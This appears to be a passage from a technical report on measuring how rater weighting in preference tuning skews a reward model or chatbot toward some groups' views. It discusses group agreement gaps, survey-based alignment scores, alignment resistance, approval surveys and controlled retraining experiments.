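Retraining the reward model without a group of raters measures that group's effect more directly than influence functions do. When a developer removes the 200 religious raters from the pool above and retrains, the fitted preference for the permissive answer rises from 70% to 80%, and the loss on the population's choices rises by 0.109. Adding up the influence scores of the removed judgments predicts that the loss will rise by only 0.057, because the formula assumes a small change and the developer has removed a fifth of the pool. Influence functions are still useful for deciding what to investigate.

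Removing a group also leaves less data, which can make the model worse for reasons unrelated to viewpoints, so the developer should compare the result with several models trained after removing 200 raters at random. Even then, removal can understate a group's importance. If younger and older secular raters hold the same views, removing only one of these groups may change little because the other supplies the same judgments.

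Reweighting is the right test of a weighting scheme because it keeps every prompt and judgment and changes only how much each one counts. Removing a group's data tests what would have happened if the group had never taken part. Both tests use only data from people who passed screening, so an auditor who suspects that screening skewed the data has to recruit some of the people it rejected.

### How well the reward model agrees with each group

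Developers usually test a reward model on ratings held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same raters supplied both the training and test ratings, this test can't detect a bias they share. Detecting it requires ratings from a separate sample of the target population, with results reported for each group.

Li and colleagues tested nine public reward models for skew. They used PRISM participants' scores to rank pairs of responses, then counted how often each model ranked a pair the way the participant had. For each participant trait, they reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

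| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Gaps between the best and worst group tend to be larger when a trait divides people into many small groups, as religion does. One model had a 10.1-point gap by religion that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The researchers suggest that an uneven supply of raters across regions may explain the differences by location, but they didn't have the rater records to check. Two models that share a base model but learned from different preference data had gaps by religion of 14.9 and 9.9 points, which suggests that the data matters.

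The highest agreement rate a reward model can reach also varies between groups. If a group splits 60 to 40 on every item, no reward model can agree with its members more than 60% of the time. If another group splits 90 to 10, a model can reach 90%. A reward model that always picked each group's favorite would still show a 30-point gap between them. The auditor should therefore compare each group's agreement rate with the best rate possible for that group. Estimating that best rate requires several ratings of each item from the group's members.

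### Matching rewards to opinion surveys

When nobody has recorded ratings by group, an auditor can use a public opinion survey. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center. Each model scored every answer option, and Yang turned the scores $r$ into percentages:

$$P(\text{option } c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(c')}}$$

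When the options had a natural order, Yang then measured how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match a group's. Suppose 20% of a group oppose a policy, 30% are neutral and 50% support it, while the model's percentages are 40, 30 and 30. To match the group, a fifth of the model's answers would have to move two steps, from "oppose" to "support", which averages 0.4 steps across all answers. The largest possible average is 2, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

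How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model was tested, with scores on the PRISM questions ranging from 0.732 to 0.930. The ranking of groups by how well the models matched them was more consistent. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. It was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but almost zero for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt hardly improved the match.

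The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so part of the alignment score is too, which could affect the ranking of groups. If the model in the example made its score gaps five times as large, its percentages would change from 40, 30 and 30 to 68, 16 and 16. A model with small gaps gives nearly even percentages, which will resemble those of any group whose answers are widely spread, whatever its opinions. Repeating the comparison at several scales would show whether the ranking changes.

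The seven models are also old, since Yang gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Reward models normally score full responses to a user, so their scores for short survey answers may not predict what they will reward in conversation. Without the raters' records, researchers cannot attribute any of these results to how the feedback was weighted.

### What alignment resistance measures

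*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a reward model contradicts the choices it learned from. It defines *alignment resistance* as the share of pairs in the preference dataset where the trained model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The researchers tested a small open reward model (435 million parameters) on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and compared it with an earlier version that had not been trained on those pairs.

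| Change after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in line with the rater's choice | 48% | 86% |
| Came into line | 26% | 74% |
| Stayed out of line | 18% | 34% |
| Went out of line | 8% | 47% |

The last two rows give the 26% rate of resistance. The paper's abstract applies this figure to parts of the dataset where a language model disagreed with the raters, but the calculation in the body covers all pairs. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged which response was more helpful or harmless, and it agreed with the rater on only about a third of the resistant pairs. The researchers conclude that noise in the ratings partly explains the resistance.

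If raters split 74 to 26 on every pair, a reward model that learned this split perfectly would still contradict 26% of their choices, so a 26% resistance rate doesn't mean that the model fails to reflect the views of 26% of people. The overall rate doesn't separate mistakes from minority opinions, and HH-RLHF has no rater identifiers with which to do so. With identifiers, a developer could calculate resistance for each group. Rates of 20% for one group and 40% for another would be a reason to investigate, after allowing for disagreement within each group.

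The study's other measure may be more useful for detecting skew in viewpoints. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each response for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature adds to the reward when the others stay the same. Training raised the estimate for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the estimate for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. An auditor could add a label for responses that lean toward permission and compare its effect on the reward under two sets of rater weights. People from different groups should check the labels, because a language model's labels may be skewed.

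### Asking people about the finished model

The most relevant evidence about skew in the finished model is what members of the target population think of its answers. The auditor shows the same random sample of answers to people from each group, without naming the model, and records the share of each group that approves. If 500 people per group each rate one answer and approval is near 60%, the standard error of the difference in approval between two groups is about 3 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 4,800 people per group.

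People may approve of an answer because they agree with it or because they consider it fair, so the wording of the question matters. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking people whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. Its standard, *maximum equal approval*, favors the answer that the same percentage of people on every side approve of, with that percentage as high as possible. The table shows invented results for three answers about assisted dying.

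| Answer | Approval among supporters of permission | Approval among supporters of prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for permission | 85% | 25% |
| Briefly summarizes both sides | 62% | 62% |
| Explains both sides in detail | 74% | 68% |

Under a strict reading, the definition selects the brief summary, because only that answer has equal approval. But Stray also describes the procedure as choosing the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. This second reading selects the detailed answer, which at least 68% of each side accept. It is more sensible, since strict equality would reject an answer that both sides like better.

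This tests neutrality between sides, regardless of how many people each side has. A model that matches a population split 90 to 10 could fail, and a model that passes could give the smaller side more weight than its share of the population. The auditor must choose a standard before calling the result a skew. Maximum equal approval also has the same problem as bridging when one side rejects accurate information, and Stray presents it as a default for when nobody knows more specifically what a good answer requires.

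Stray rejects the simpler test of whether talking to a model changes how people intend to vote. He describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models moved voting intentions toward Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. He argues that this shift alone doesn't prove bias, because a good argument should sometimes change people's minds. A model trained never to change anyone's vote might leave out relevant facts.

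### Political tests of chatbots

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked chatbots political questions and classified each answer as presenting the left's position, the right's or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the share of answers in each category.

| Model | Answers giving only the left's position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
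| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) describes the same contrast between Gemini and ChatGPT. The percentages would all be consistent with a test of 30 answers per model, in which case Claude and Grok would have differed by one answer. The differences between GPT-5.5 and Gemini are too large for such a small sample to matter.

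A test like this needs a definition of the center, which varies by country. University of Copenhagen researchers gave several chatbots a questionnaire for candidates in Denmark's 2022 general election (*Researchers*, 2026). All of them scored at or to the left of the center by Danish standards. Neither test measured whether people on each side found the answers fair.

Even a clear lean doesn't prove that the developer weighted raters unequally. The model may have picked it up in pretraining, before any rating began, or the raters themselves may lean that way and the model could match them perfectly. Instructions to raters can also shift all their choices in one direction, and written principles or hidden instructions at the time of use can have a similar effect. In the Post's test, Grok took only the right's side on transgender rights, which matches the public position of Elon Musk, who controls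 Grok's developer, xAI. The Decoder considers this a sign of deliberate intervention. That is plausible, but a result on one topic isn't enough to tell whether the developer used ratings, principles or instructions.

### Separating weights from other causes

To isolate the effect of the rater weights, a developer can train two versions that differ only in those weights. Both start from the same model and use the same ratings, instructions, β and number of training steps. One version gives every rater equal total weight by dividing by the number of comparisons each rater made, and the other uses the production weights. The same people then rate answers from both versions and from the model before preference tuning.

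| Version | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Tuned with equal weights | 63% | 60% | 3 points |
| Tuned with production weights | 68% | 56% | 12 points |

Tuning with production weights added 11 points to the original gap. Tuning with equal weights would have added 2, so the production weights account for the other 9. They also reduced the second group's approval from 60% to 56%, which an auditor couldn't see from the gap alone. The auditor should subtract the groups in the same order each time, because otherwise a change from −1 to 3, which is 4 points, could look like a change of 2.

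The 9-point effect of these weights is specific to this pipeline. With a larger β or a different starting model, the same weights might have added 3 points or 20. The 2 points may include effects of screening, written instructions and the choice of prompts, since both tuned versions share them. If the developer wants to represent a population, a third version with population weights would be a more relevant comparison than the version with equal weights. The table of effective shares can then help identify which stage produced the unequal weights.

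Two training runs with the same data can also give different results because of random choices, such as the order of the examples. Suppose the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per version, the 9-point difference has a standard error of 4.2 points. With five runs of each version, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 13 points. The 2 points from tuning with equal weights would still be hard to distinguish from zero. Error in the approval survey adds to this uncertainty.

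To test how much the results depend on who happened to sign up, the developer can draw new sets of raters from the existing pool, allowing the same rater to be drawn more than once, and train a model on each set. Repeating the training with the same raters can't show this. The developer can also shuffle the production weights among the raters as a control. Unequal weights make results noisier no matter which raters have them, and shuffling keeps the weights unequal but breaks their connection to the groups. If models with shuffled weights have an average gap of about 3 points, the other 9 points of the 12-point gap come from which raters had the large weights.

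Training dozens of full models this way would be expensive, so a developer can run most of the repetitions on the reward model or a smaller policy and save the full-size runs for the final comparison. This assumes that the smaller model responds similarly to the feedback weights, which the developer should check with at least one full-size run of each version.

### What an outsider can test

Anyone with access to a chatbot can recruit people from several groups and measure how much they approve of its answers. Outsiders can therefore show that a model serves some groups better than others, even if they don't know why. By repeating the test after each update, they can also find out roughly when a gap appeared, though they may not be able to tell what caused it, because the developer may have changed many things at once.

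Outsiders can also test earlier versions of an open-weight model if its developer releases them from several stages of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to compare three stages of Tulu 3, a public model built on Meta's Llama, before and after preference tuning. A similar comparison could show whether a political lean appeared before preference tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for newly generated comparisons in Tulu 3's training, so a change at that stage could reflect GPT-4o's ratings rather than people's preferences.

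Outsiders can also test public reward models and reweight public preference datasets that include rater identifiers. These experiments show how weighting can affect a model, but not how a company's private weights affected its own. Outsiders can attribute a gap to those weights only if the company publishes its effective shares and the results of a version of the model trained with equal weights, or lets an independent auditor train one.
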